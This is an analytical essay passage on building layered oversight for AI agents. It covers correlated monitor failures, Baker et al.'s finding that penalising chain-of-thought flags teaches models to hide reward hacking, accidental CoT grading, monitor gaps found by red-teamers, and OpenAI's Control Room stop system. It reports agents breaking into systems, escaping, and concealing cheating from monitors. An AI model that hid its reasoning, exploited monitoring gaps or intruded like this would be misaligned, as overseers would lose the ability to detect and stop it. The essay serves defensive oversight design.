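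The paper's discussion claims that representation engineering is prone to faked good behaviour but avoids debate's other weaknesses. The last row contradicts this, and so does the paper's analysis, which calls dangerous generalisation a key problem for representation engineering. The broader claim that the pair "prevents almost all failure modes" still holds, since only one condition affects both. But that condition affects six of the seven techniques, so combining methods helps least against the most widespread weakness the paper finds.

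The cost row also differs from the others. If debate proves too expensive, adding a cheap technique does not make it affordable, because a company has to pay for both.

The paper is inconsistent about another technique, iterated amplification, in which people divide hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems. The table lists it as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but the text describes both as risks. Counting them gives the technique four weaknesses instead of two, which undermines the paper's claim that it is among the least vulnerable techniques.

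Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the yes-or-no marks in their table are not enough to calculate φ. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might still fail on different models, but a single shared condition could cause most failures if it is common enough. The table is more useful for deciding which pairs to test than for estimating how safe any pair is.

### One chain of thought, several monitors

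Monitors can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. Much of OpenAI's monitoring uses the agent's chain of thought. If the company added reviewers from three other developers, they would all still read the same text. An agent whose reasoning no longer reflected its actions could mislead all the reviewers at once, however differently they were trained.

Suppose three monitors read an agent's reasoning. Each misses 10% of harmful sessions when the reasoning reveals what the agent is doing, and 90% when it does not. If the reasoning is uninformative in 5% of harmful sessions, about 3.7% of harmful sessions get past all three monitors, and nearly all of those come from that 5%. Doubling the monitors to six reduces the figure only to 2.7%. Adding a fourth monitor to the original three reduces it to 1.1% if the new one reads network logs and misses 30% of cases whatever the agent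 writes.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning roughly how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from what a model reveals as it works. In the example, if uninformative reasoning became twice as common, the three monitors would jointly miss about 7.4% of harmful sessions, even with no change to the monitors. Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning could cause the same kind of loss.

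OpenAI's activation probes and its checks against network logs depend less on readable reasoning. Both can be wrong, but they may still work when the written reasoning is dishonest. The replay of July's incident cannot show how well they would work in that case, because the agents involved did not hide their plans.

### The case against defence in depth

Adding layers can be a poor choice even when their ordinary failures are uncorrelated, because a capable adversary can look for the one action that every layer misses. All five gates in Yang's study missed the same 2 of the 560 harmful actions, or about 0.4%. That rate is reassuring if agents misbehave haphazardly, but much less so if an agent can work out which actions the gates miss. Similarly, a government's hackers may get through several ordinary firewalls but would have more trouble with one very secure system.

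Each extra layer also adds complexity. Layers can interfere with one another, and their software gives an attacker more to exploit. The whole system becomes harder for any one person to understand, so mistakes in its safety case are easier to overlook.

Another objection is that building several layers divides limited effort. A team with one researcher will probably achieve more by finishing one layer than by starting five. A field busy with small safeguards may also neglect the harder problem of building highly capable systems that reliably do what people intend.

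Suppose the same money buys either one layer that misses 1% of harmful actions or two layers that miss 10% each. If the two layers fail independently, the choices are equally good, because together the two layers also miss 1%. Any positive correlation between their failures makes the single strong layer better.

This comparison assumes that the company knows how good its layers are. Suppose instead that each layer has an independent 5% chance of a hidden fault that makes it useless. The strong layer then misses about 6% on average, mostly because of the hidden fault. The two weaker layers together miss about 2.1% if their ordinary misses are independent, and about 6.2% if φ is 0.5. A company that doubts its own safety case therefore has a good reason to want layers, but correlated failures can eliminate the advantage.

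Work on a single layer also has diminishing returns, so the first month on a new layer may achieve more than another month on a mature one. People with different skills can't all work usefully on the same layer, and different dangers may need different safeguards.

Imperfect layers can also slow an agent down and give warning. Suppose an agent needs ten attempts to get past a barrier, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of raising an alert. The chance of at least one alert by the time the agent gets through is about 89%. If the monitor does not recognise this kind of attempt at all, more attempts won't make an alert more likely. A warning also helps only if people act on it in time, which OpenAI's staff did not do before July's break-in.

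On balance, these objections are strongest when the layers are similar and weak and the system can study them. They are much weaker when a different kind of safeguard is added to one that already works well, especially if the new one gives people time to respond.

### When is a different layer worth more than another copy?

A second layer matters only for the harmful actions that the existing layer misses. What a company needs to know is therefore the second layer's miss rate on those actions. If the two layers are equally good overall, that rate is

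miss rate after the other layer has missed = p + φ(1 − p)

If two layers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their failures have a correlation of 0.5, the second layer misses 55% of the harmful actions that get past the first. A second layer that misses half of all harmful actions, but fails independently of the first, would therefore add more protection.

Yang's results fit this rule fairly well. When one judge missed an action, a second judge also missed it about half the time. On the largest collection of actions, where the rules missed only 6%, pairing them with a judge beat pairing two judges in all 12 comparisons. On the unfamiliar collection, where the rules missed 53%, pairing them with a judge had a clear advantage in only one of 12. Using a different kind of layer stopped helping at about the point where the rules missed half the actions, which is also how often a second judge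 missed what the first had missed.

Duplicating a layer is the better choice when its failures happen at random. A second on-call engineer, or a second server running the same monitor, can take over when the first is unavailable. Neither helps if both engineers were given the same mistaken instruction or the monitor has a blind spot. A company should therefore find out why a layer fails before deciding whether to duplicate it.

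Using layers that differ from each other can also block more harmless actions. If two gates each wrongly block 5% of harmless actions independently, together they block nearly 10%. If they wrongly block the same actions, the total stays at 5%. A company has to weigh the extra false alarms against the harmful actions that one gate would miss and a different one would catch.

Layers with different names or suppliers can still make the same mistakes. A human reviewer who sees a monitor's verdict before examining the evidence may also repeat its error, so Ghanem recommends asking reviewers to record their own judgement first. For AI systems that check one another's work, he proposes a direct measurement, which compares how often the checker misses the other system's faults with how often it misses faults from an unrelated source. If it misses 30% of the other system's faults but only 10% of the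 unrelated ones, the ratio of 3 is evidence that the two systems fail together.

Developers would need to repeat that measurement whenever a model changes, and they may not always know when one does. For one judge in the gate study, Yang requested a particular model but received answers from an older version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was a field in the log.

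## Can a component gain a new function along the way?

A layer is easier to justify if it is useful before the rest of the system exists, even if its first use differs from the one the company will eventually need. An engineer looking for bugs might record everything an agent does, and months later an investigator might use the same records to work out how a password leaked. Much of the theory behind such changes of function comes from biology, where researchers had to explain how living things came to depend on parts that seem useless alone.

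### Irreducible complexity

The biochemist Michael Behe gave the puzzle its best-known form in his book *Darwin's Black Box* (1996). He called a system irreducibly complex if it has several interacting parts and stops working when any one of them is missing. His example was a mousetrap, which without its spring catches no mice, rather than slightly fewer. Behe argued that evolution could not produce such a system through small improvements, because the earlier versions would not have worked, and he concluded that an intelligent designer must have been responsible.

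Biologists reject the argument, and the scientific community regards intelligent design as pseudoscience. Behe's definition describes what happens when a finished system loses a part, but his conclusion is about the system's history. To connect them, he has to assume that earlier versions had the same parts doing the same jobs. Behe accepted that an indirect route was possible in principle, but thought it very unlikely for a complicated system. Biologists had already described such routes and have since documented many more.

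A team that refuses to build a monitor until the company has a response team similarly assumes that a monitor is useful only for raising alerts.

### Routes to interdependent parts

The first route is co-option, in which a part built for one function comes to serve another. Darwin's example was the swim bladder, a gas-filled organ that keeps fish afloat, which he thought had become the lung. Biologists now believe a simple lung became the swim bladder instead, but that is still co-option. In 1982 Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba proposed the word "exaptation" for a feature that now helps an organism in a role natural selection did not shape it for. Feathers probably kept some dinosaurs warm long before any of their descendants flew.

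A part can also start as a helpful extra and become indispensable later. The geneticist Hermann Muller described this in 1918, long before Behe. For example, a company might add an AI reviewer to sort its monitor's alerts. Staff could manage without it at first, but it saves so much time that the company starts running ten times as many agents. If the reviewer then fails, staff face far more alerts than they can read. The system has become irreducibly complex in Behe's sense, although it worked at every stage.

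Other systems need temporary scaffolding during construction. Builders of a stone arch rest the stones on a wooden frame and remove the frame once the last stone is in place. The finished arch collapses if it loses a stone, so someone who never saw the frame might wonder how anybody built it. In an oversight system, a person who approves each risky action can serve as the frame while engineers test an automatic stop mechanism. The company can stop requiring approval once the mechanism works, but if it does so too early, it will have no reliable way to stop a risky action.

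The least intuitive route is constructive neutral evolution, in which parts come to depend on each other without making the system any better. If one part can make up for another's defects, the second part can lose an ability without harming the system, but it then cannot work without the first. For example, one molecular pump in fungi has a ring made of three kinds of protein, while the ancestral ring had two. A gene was accidentally duplicated and the two copies lost different abilities, so the fungus now needs both.

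Something similar can happen when a company sets up a central logging service and its product teams gradually stop keeping their own records. The central records may be no better than the old ones, but switching off the service would now leave the company with no new records. An engineer who tests a layer's value by removing it would therefore overestimate how much it had improved safety. It would be fairer to compare the current system with the one that existed before the layer was added.

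### An experiment with evolving programs

Fossils rarely preserve every intermediate step, so researchers have looked for systems where they can observe each one. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied computer programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for computing time. Each population had 3,600 programs, all descended from the same ancestor, which could only copy itself.

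A program earned extra computing time by performing any of nine logical operations. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings of 32 bits and marks every position where they match. No single mutation of the ancestor could produce even the simplest operation. The researchers varied which operations earned a reward:

| Operations that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
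| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more programs, about 21.5 million different ones on average, compared with 12.2 million in the first row. Without rewards for simpler operations, selection did not preserve the pieces from which EQU could develop. But no particular simpler operation was essential, because each was missing from at least one of the 23 programs that directly preceded EQU.

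Lenski and colleagues examined one successful population. The first program there to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. The program was irreducibly complex by Behe's test, yet the researchers had a complete record of how it evolved, one or a few mutations at a time. Of those 35, 22 were also needed for simpler operations.

In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also removed at least one operation the parent program could perform. The gain outweighed the loss because EQU earned the largest reward. In the population the researchers studied closely, the step just before EQU cut the program's fitness by more than half, and when they reversed that step, the program could no longer perform EQU.

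The researchers anticipated the objection that they had made success likely by choosing the rewards. They replied that useful intermediate stages are exactly what evolutionary theory requires. The experiment shows that such stages can lead to a complex function, but not how often suitable stages are available in nature or to an AI company.

### What engineers can do that evolution cannot

Natural selection cannot favour a part because it will be useful later, but a company can buy one for that reason. In the earlier example, the better monitor cost 10 points and averted 2.5 points of harm with the poor stop mechanism, or 22.5 with the good one. If the chance that the company will get the good stop mechanism is p, the monitor's expected benefit is

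2.5 + 20p

The monitor is then worth building if p is at least 37.5%. If it also has a second use worth 4 points whatever happens to the stop mechanism, p only needs to be at least 17.5%. If the second use is worth at least 7.5 points, the monitor is worth building even if the company never improves its stop mechanism. A second use is therefore most valuable to a team that doubts whether the rest of the system will ever be built.

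Engineers also have less freedom to fail. Lenski and colleagues could start 50 populations and let 27 of them fail to evolve EQU, and a program that lost half its fitness harmed nobody. A company that weakens one safeguard to build a better one exposes its customers, and sometimes strangers, to risk until the better one is in place.

### Monitors as research instruments

A monitor's first job is to raise alerts while someone can still act. OpenAI also tracks its monitors' flags across training steps to investigate how training contributes to misbehaviour. It had done much the same with the research model's reasoning after the Hugging Face break-in.

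This second use still works at error rates that would make a monitor useless for paging staff. Suppose misbehaviour triples during training, from 0.1% of sessions to 0.3%, and the monitor has 60% recall and a 0.5% false alarm rate. It flags about 560 of 100,000 sessions early in training, and only one in nine of those flags is correct. Late in training, it flags about 680 of 100,000. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, so researchers have good evidence that something has changed, even though most of the flags are wrong.

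The research use was therefore worth having before anyone could respond to alerts quickly, because researchers can count flags weeks after a session ends. But what they find has no effect unless somebody can change the training.

The calculation assumes that recall stays constant. If misbehaviour triples while the model also becomes better at hiding it, and recall falls from 60% to 20%, the monitor flags about as many sessions at the end as at the start, so the researchers don't see the increase.

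A monitor has to do more when it moves in the other direction, from studying agents to guarding against them. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks in July and August 2026 trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring as it was before the company expanded it. Diario TI reports that the monitor started only when an agent returned control to the user. That is enough for reviewing finished work, but an agent could postpone its review indefinitely by continuing to act.

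The testers also found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the system did not check moments when agents compressed their earlier work. A random gap of that size would hardly affect a researcher's estimate of how often agents misbehave, but a gap of any size matters to a security team, because an agent that finds it could misbehave there undetected. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses. The exercise was a pilot, and OpenAI could withhold information it considered confidential.

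### Interpretability probes as production filters

Probes began as research tools and later became safeguards. Researchers introduced linear probes in 2016 to learn what information a neural network holds at different stages of its calculations. Ten years later, Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reported that the work behind it had helped the company use probes to detect people seeking help with carrying out cyberattacks.

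The original design was not ready for that job. A simple linear probe scores each token (a short piece of text) and averages the scores. If a harmful request sits inside hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary computer code, the average hardly moves. The team's redesigned probe scores short stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest result. The paper compares both with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the prompt and judges it:

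| Classifier | Attacks missed in short prompts | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Attacks missed after an AI model disguised them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 14% | 99% | 48% |
| Redesigned probe | 9% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 21% |

The new design solved the problem of length, but disguised attacks remained a problem. The language model handled them better than the probe did, though it still missed a fifth of them and costs more than 10,000 times as much to run. When the team sent only the most doubtful 8% of prompts to the language model, the combination had a lower overall error than either part alone, although the uncertainty was wide.

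This kind of filter can refuse requests automatically, so it is useful before a company has a response team. Most of the effort goes into adapting the research tool. Even then, the probes in these experiments monitor only what users send, so they would not detect an agent that starts misbehaving during an ordinary task.

In OpenAI's cascade, by contrast, the probes only pass possible problems to later stages. They check every token a model produces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), but they are much less useful until those later stages exist.

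### Logs as evidence

Engineers usually keep logs to find out why software failed. After the July break-in, investigators used records to reconstruct what the agents had done and why. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* mentions about 70,000 notes and messages and more than a thousand transcripts of reasoning. The agents had written the notes to help one another, and the notes later became some of the best evidence about the agents.

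Some of that evidence was already gone. On 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, which removed the fault but also erased the agents' first message board. This is normal in debugging, since nobody needs the old files once the service works. But an investigator needs records that survive the repair and that an agent cannot alter. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that OpenAI now recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage, which nobody can edit later.

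Of the three components, logs have the strongest case for being built early. They are useful without a monitor, a response team or a stop mechanism, and events that go unrecorded can't be logged later. In August, OpenAI reviewed past activity and found that its agent had intruded into an Australian health portal in June. Without records, OpenAI might never have learned of the intrusion.

Conversations with users can serve a similar purpose. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how a reasoning model can find unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour from the way users respond. For example, a user's complaint that an agent deleted a file without permission can reveal a problem that no monitor was looking for.

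Records can gain new uses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes building new evaluations from failures seen during internal use. Similarly, a list of running jobs kept for scheduling can help staff find the ones they need to stop. But stored records also create a privacy risk. Some customers have agreements under which OpenAI retains none of their data, and Diario TI notes that honouring these agreements can leave the monitors with less context.

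### When the new function destroys the old one

If a developer uses a monitor's verdict to train the model, that training can change the evidence the monitor later reads.

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task, and training strengthens the ways that earn a high reward. Models often discover reward hacks, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. If a monitor can recognise a reward hack from the model's chain of thought, it is tempting to reduce the reward whenever the monitor detects one.

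Baker and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, for example by making a test pass without writing a working program. The model often wrote down its plan to cheat, so a second model, the monitor, could catch it by reading its reasoning. The researchers then penalized reasoning that the monitor flagged. A little of this pressure helped, but with more, the model kept cheating and stopped revealing its intention, and the monitor lost much of its ability to detect the cheating.

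A simplified example, with illustrative numbers, shows why. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 40% of the time, cheating always gets full marks, and the penalty is 0.8:

| What the model does | Average score | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes down its plan | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without writing down its plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty makes honest work earn more reward than open cheating, as the developer intended. But hidden cheating earns more than either, and a larger penalty makes no difference because the monitor never applies it to hidden cheating. Early in training, the model may hardly ever cheat without mentioning it, so honest work can become more common for a while, but once hidden cheating occurs, training strengthens it.

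The result changes if the monitor can also recognise cheating from the model's actions. If it catches a share r of the hidden cheating, that behaviour earns 1 − 0.8r on average, and honest work is better only if r is above 75%. Doubling the penalty lowers the threshold to 37.5%. More generally,

necessary detection rate = (reward for cheating − reward for honest work) ÷ penalty

A penalty can therefore work where the monitor can detect misbehavior from a model's actions, but it fails where the monitor depends on the model's own account of what it is doing.

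The developer may also mistake the failure for success. As the model stops describing its plans, the number of alerts falls, just as it would if the model had stopped cheating, so the developer can't use the alert count to tell that the alarm has failed.

In the evolving programs, a mutation removed an old function by changing the program itself, whereas here the monitor's code stays the same and its evidence gets worse. A spare copy of the monitor therefore does not help, though a monitor that reads network logs still might, as in the earlier example with four monitors.

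### Does ordinary training do the same damage?

Developers can affect a model's reasoning even if they avoid penalising it. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully, and that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A developer could choose a smaller model that reasons for longer and get comparable ability with better monitorability, but this would take more computing.

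Another study tested whether models could change their reasoning on request, for instance by avoiding certain words while solving a problem. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports that the study covered 13 models and more than 13,000 tasks. The models succeeded between 0.1% and about 15.4% of the time. OpenAI, which led the study, presented this weakness as good news in the title, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The result is only partly reassuring, because a model that cannot hide its reasoning when asked might still learn to do so over a long period of training.

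OpenAI has since become more pessimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that predict text better before any reinforcement learning can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes, as can training on text that other models produced. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

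These findings are compatible with the December result, which concerned the training used at that time. They suggest that a developer who never penalises reasoning can still lose some of the monitor's value, though probably more slowly than one who does.

### Accidental grading

Some developers have also exposed chains of thought to the reward process by mistake. During parts of training, OpenAI's automated graders had access to the reasoning of several models they were scoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's claim that this probably did little damage.

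OpenAI's main evidence was that seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the monitorability score. The reviewer judged that this removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

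The remaining concern is that training could suppress rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected sessions, and the grader marked down only those. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and an average monitorability score would not change. The reviewer put the chance of this general kind of suppression at perhaps 3%. Even if it happened, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had a bad goal.

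We don't know how much training this would take. The affected grader scored 1.5% of sessions for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the scenario involves 0.1% of 1.5%, or 15 sessions in a million. The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error, which makes this particular scenario look more likely to do damage than it should. Its broader point is still correct, because training at this scale is so large that a tiny share can still be a lot. If the total is ten trillion tokens, which is the review's rough guess, the corrected share is about 150 million tokens.

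Anthropic has made similar mistakes more than once. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's monitoring partly depended on keeping chains of thought out of the reward function's input, and the company had lost control of that condition. The reward may not have punished honest reasoning, since a grader's scores don't necessarily depend on everything in its input.

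### Keeping the monitor out of the reward

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 recommend that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines also recommend adjusting graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. The two recommendations are compatible because a grader can still penalise cheating it recognises from a model's actions or results.

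Hiding the reasoning from graders is not enough if the monitor affects training in other ways. If a model cheated successfully in 100 sessions and wrote down its plan in 80, and the developer discarded those 80 because the monitor flagged them, the only cheating left in the training data would be the 20 sessions with no written plan. OpenAI's policy of keeping flagged samples in training therefore matters as much as its policy of leaving their rewards unchanged.

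The drawback of this policy is that all 100 sessions still earn a reward for cheating. It is better to repair the task so that the cheat no longer works, whatever the model writes. This still puts some pressure on the monitor, because developers repair only the cheats they find. But a repair removes the reward for both open and hidden versions of the same cheat, so the model gains much less by concealing its plans.

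Choosing between finished models can have a similar effect. If a developer trains ten versions and releases the one with the fewest alerts, it may pick the best-behaved version or the one that conceals the most. Measuring monitorability separately would help tell them apart, and OpenAI has published test data and code that other developers can use to do this. The scores may still miss the kind of rare omissions that worried Redwood Research's reviewer.

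A rule about what graders can see also needs a check that developers are following it. OpenAI discovered its accidental grading only after it built an automatic detector for such training and applied it to past runs. Anthropic's later error had affected three models by the time the company reported it.

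## Can the layers be built as separate modules?

A company that builds its oversight over several years will have to interrupt the work many times. Budgets shrink, engineers leave, and a new model arrives while the monitor for the old one is half finished. The company loses more or less work each time depending on how it has divided the job. One option is to divide it into modules, which are parts that a team can build, test and replace without changing the rest of the system.

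### Simon's two watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) compares two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each had about 1,000 parts. Tempus built each watch in one go, and if the telephone rang before he finished, the watch fell to pieces. Hora put ten parts together into a subassembly that held together on its own, joined ten of those into a larger one, and joined ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he was interrupted, he lost only the subassembly he was working on.

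Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he gets through 1,000 additions in a row. Hora has 111 assemblies to complete (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each needs only ten additions in a row. If p is the chance of an interruption and n is the number of additions in a row, the average number of additions it takes to finish one assembly is

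(1 ÷ (1 − p)ⁿ − 1) ÷ p

| | Tempus | Hora |
|---|---|---|
| Assemblies per watch | 1 | 111 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | about 1 in 23,000 | about 90% |
| Average additions per assembly | about 2,316,000 | about 10.6 |
| Average additions per watch | about 2,316,000 | about 1,174 |

Tempus therefore takes nearly 2,000 times as long. Simon's own answer was about 4,000, in a passage from *The Sciences of the Artificial* that Hapgood's *simons watchmakers and the future of courseware* (2016) quotes. According to discussion questions from MIT, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch noticed that Simon's calculation is off by a factor of two. In effect, Simon counted five additions for each of Hora's attempts, which is the average number lost when the telephone rings. But nine in ten attempts succeed, and each of those takes all ten additions.

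Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often interruptions happen. If the chance falls to 0.1% per part, Tempus takes only about 1.5 times as long as Hora. With no interruptions, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora must also join his subassemblies, making 1,110 additions per watch.

In oversight, a stable subassembly is a layer that keeps working if the company cancels the next project. A stop mechanism that staff can operate by hand qualifies because it does not need a monitor. An alert format that two teams have agreed on but neither has started using does not qualify. Unlike Hora's watch subassemblies, which stay finished, a monitor tuned to one model may miss more when the next model arrives, so the company has to spend part of its effort maintaining old modules.

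### Information hiding and design rules

Subassemblies are useful only if they fit together, so someone has to decide early where they will join. The computer scientist David Parnas proposed a rule for this in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). His example was a small indexing program that took lines of text, listed a version of each line starting with each of its words, and sorted the list alphabetically.

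Parnas compared two ways of dividing the program. The first followed the order of the work, with separate modules to read, rotate, sort and print the lines. Every module relied on how the program stored lines in memory, so changing the storage meant rewriting all of them. The second division put storage in its own module, and the others requested text from it, so a change to the storage affected only that module.

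Parnas's rule of information hiding is to list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and confine each one to a single module. Oversight divided into detection, investigation and stopping can still break this rule. For example, the stop mechanism might halt any run that the monitor scores above 0.8. When the monitoring team retrains its model, a score of 0.8 may mean something different, and the stop team then has to choose a new threshold. If the monitor instead sends an order to stop a named run, its team can change the scoring without involving anyone else.

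Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark developed the idea into an economic theory in *Design Rules* (2000), drawing mainly on the computer industry and IBM's System/360 machines of the 1960s. Design rules are decisions every team must follow. They settle which modules exist, what each one does, how they connect, and how to test whether a module fits. A team can change anything else in its own module without asking the others.

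Separate modules help partly because a company can keep the redesigns that work and discard the ones that don't. Suppose the monitoring and stop teams each try a redesign that is equally likely to add 4 points of protection or to remove 4. If the company must accept or reject both together, it gains 8 points a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 2. If it can judge them separately, it gains an average of 2 points from each, for a total of 4. This example assumes that the company can measure each effect and that the two effects add up, which is not quite true of steps in a chain.

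Mistakes in the rules are hard to fix because every module follows them. For example, if the rules name each run but don't distinguish the agents within it, a team that later wants to stop a single agent may have to ask every other team to change its code.

### How Control Room stops a job

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that fits this pattern closely. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks all the work its models do on the company's research infrastructure and can stop any of it. The service connects two other components, the workload and the inference engine. The workload is the code for a job, such as a training experiment, an evaluation or a data-processing task. The inference engine is the software that runs a model on the company's chips. One job can use several models on several engines, and one engine can serve several jobs.

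ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. When a researcher starts a job, its code registers with Control Room and receives a job identifier.
2. The code attaches that identifier to every request for model output.
3. Before answering a request, the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
4. If a person or a monitor orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
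5. The engines then refuse every request that carries the identifier, whichever model it is for.

A job can keep producing output for up to 35 seconds after the order to stop it. The delay comes from a cache, a store of recent answers that saves the system from repeating every check. If an engine receives 100 requests a second from one job and reuses each permission for 35 seconds, it checks once instead of 3,500 times. But if somebody stops the job just after a check, the engine can keep answering for almost 35 seconds. Parnas warned that information hiding can make a program slower because modules call one another so often. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

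If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines fail closed, meaning they refuse all requests until it works again. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says this arrangement already applied to research on frontier models and would cover the remaining research within days.

The check offers no protection if someone runs an engine without it. OpenAI therefore uses AI agents and ordinary programs to search continuously for engines that lack Control Room or have the connection switched off. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that the searches cover both accidents and deliberate attempts to avoid the check.

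A stopped job loses access to the model, but its code can keep running, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out. If an agent has already started an ordinary script that copies files to another server, Control Room does not end the script, so staff still need containment or a way to shut down the machine. Control Room also does not cover the infrastructure that serves customers. OpenAI considers that infrastructure more centralised already and says it can withdraw models there quickly, but Diario TI notes that the company gives no times.

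### Why the stop is at the engines

OpenAI put the stop command in the inference engine rather than in researchers' own code because, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), many different people write research code and change it often. The inference code has only a few versions, and they are more uniform. A stop in the engine also works when an experiment's code is faulty, whereas a stop inside that code might fail with it.

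Suppose 200 teams write research code and four versions of the engine software serve them all. If each team has an independent 98% chance of building the stop correctly, the chance that all 200 succeed is under 2%. If the stop is built into the four engine versions instead, each with the same 98% chance, the chance that all four are correct is about 92%. In both cases, the company can stop 98% of the work on average, assuming the work is split equally among the teams and among the engine versions. But engineers can test four versions much more thoroughly than 200 separate implementations, and they have fewer gaps to find before an agent does.

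Only a handful of teams have to do careful safety work, instead of 200. Researchers still have to register their jobs, but this takes little effort, and a job that skips registration presumably gets no output. Nobody has to persuade each team to make time for a stop mechanism.

Baldwin and Clark have a name for this kind of change. In "inversion", designers take a function that many modules perform separately and move it into one module that all of them share. Control Room's common rules can be quite short as a result:

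| Team | What it must do | What it can change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Register each job and attach its identifier to requests | The experiment and its code |
| Inference engineers | Check permission before producing output | How the engines run models |
| Monitoring team | Name the job in any stop order | How the monitor detects and rates misbehaviour |
| Control Room team | Record stops and answer permission checks | How the service stores and caches its answers |

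For example, the monitoring team could replace any layer of its cascade, and no researcher would have to edit an experiment.

Control Room shortens only the last step, carrying out a stop order. Its 35-second maximum starts when it receives the order, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI does not say how long an order takes to arrive after a monitor or a person notices a problem. In the September escape, the automatic stop failed, but staff were also confused about whether the run should stop. OpenAI's August rule gives responders 30 minutes to clear an alert, about fifty times Control Room's maximum. A monitor can avoid that wait by sending the order itself, but it might stop harmless jobs.

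### An inventory and a checkpoint

Registration also gives OpenAI a list of what its models are doing across its research. With a complete list in July, staff might have found the last version of the models behind the break-in well before the 29th.

OpenAI's searches for engines outside the system are one test of whether the list is complete. Another would be to compare the list with the company's chip usage. If 10,000 chips are busy running models and registered jobs account for only 9,700 of them, somebody needs to find out what the other 300 are doing. This check would not depend on people registering their jobs honestly.

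Registration is a convenient point to enforce other rules. OpenAI requires every research job that uses agents to have an approved safety case, and registration links the job to it. Without a common checkpoint, each team would have to remember this requirement itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, had already called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

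The link shows that a safety case exists but not that it is correct. A researcher might register a job under a safety case that assumes no internet access, then later add a tool that provides it. The identifier would still be valid, and Control Room would keep granting permission unless something else detected the change.

### What outsiders have not checked

All the figures for Control Room come from OpenAI, and Diario TI notes that nobody has independently validated them. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not said how often it has used the system to end a job, or how many false alerts led to a stop. Knowing the number of false stops would help other developers decide whether to let their monitors stop jobs without a person's approval.

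Outside organisations have begun assessing OpenAI's other safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess, which concern whether models have tried or learned to work against their developers and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. None covers how quickly a job stops. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

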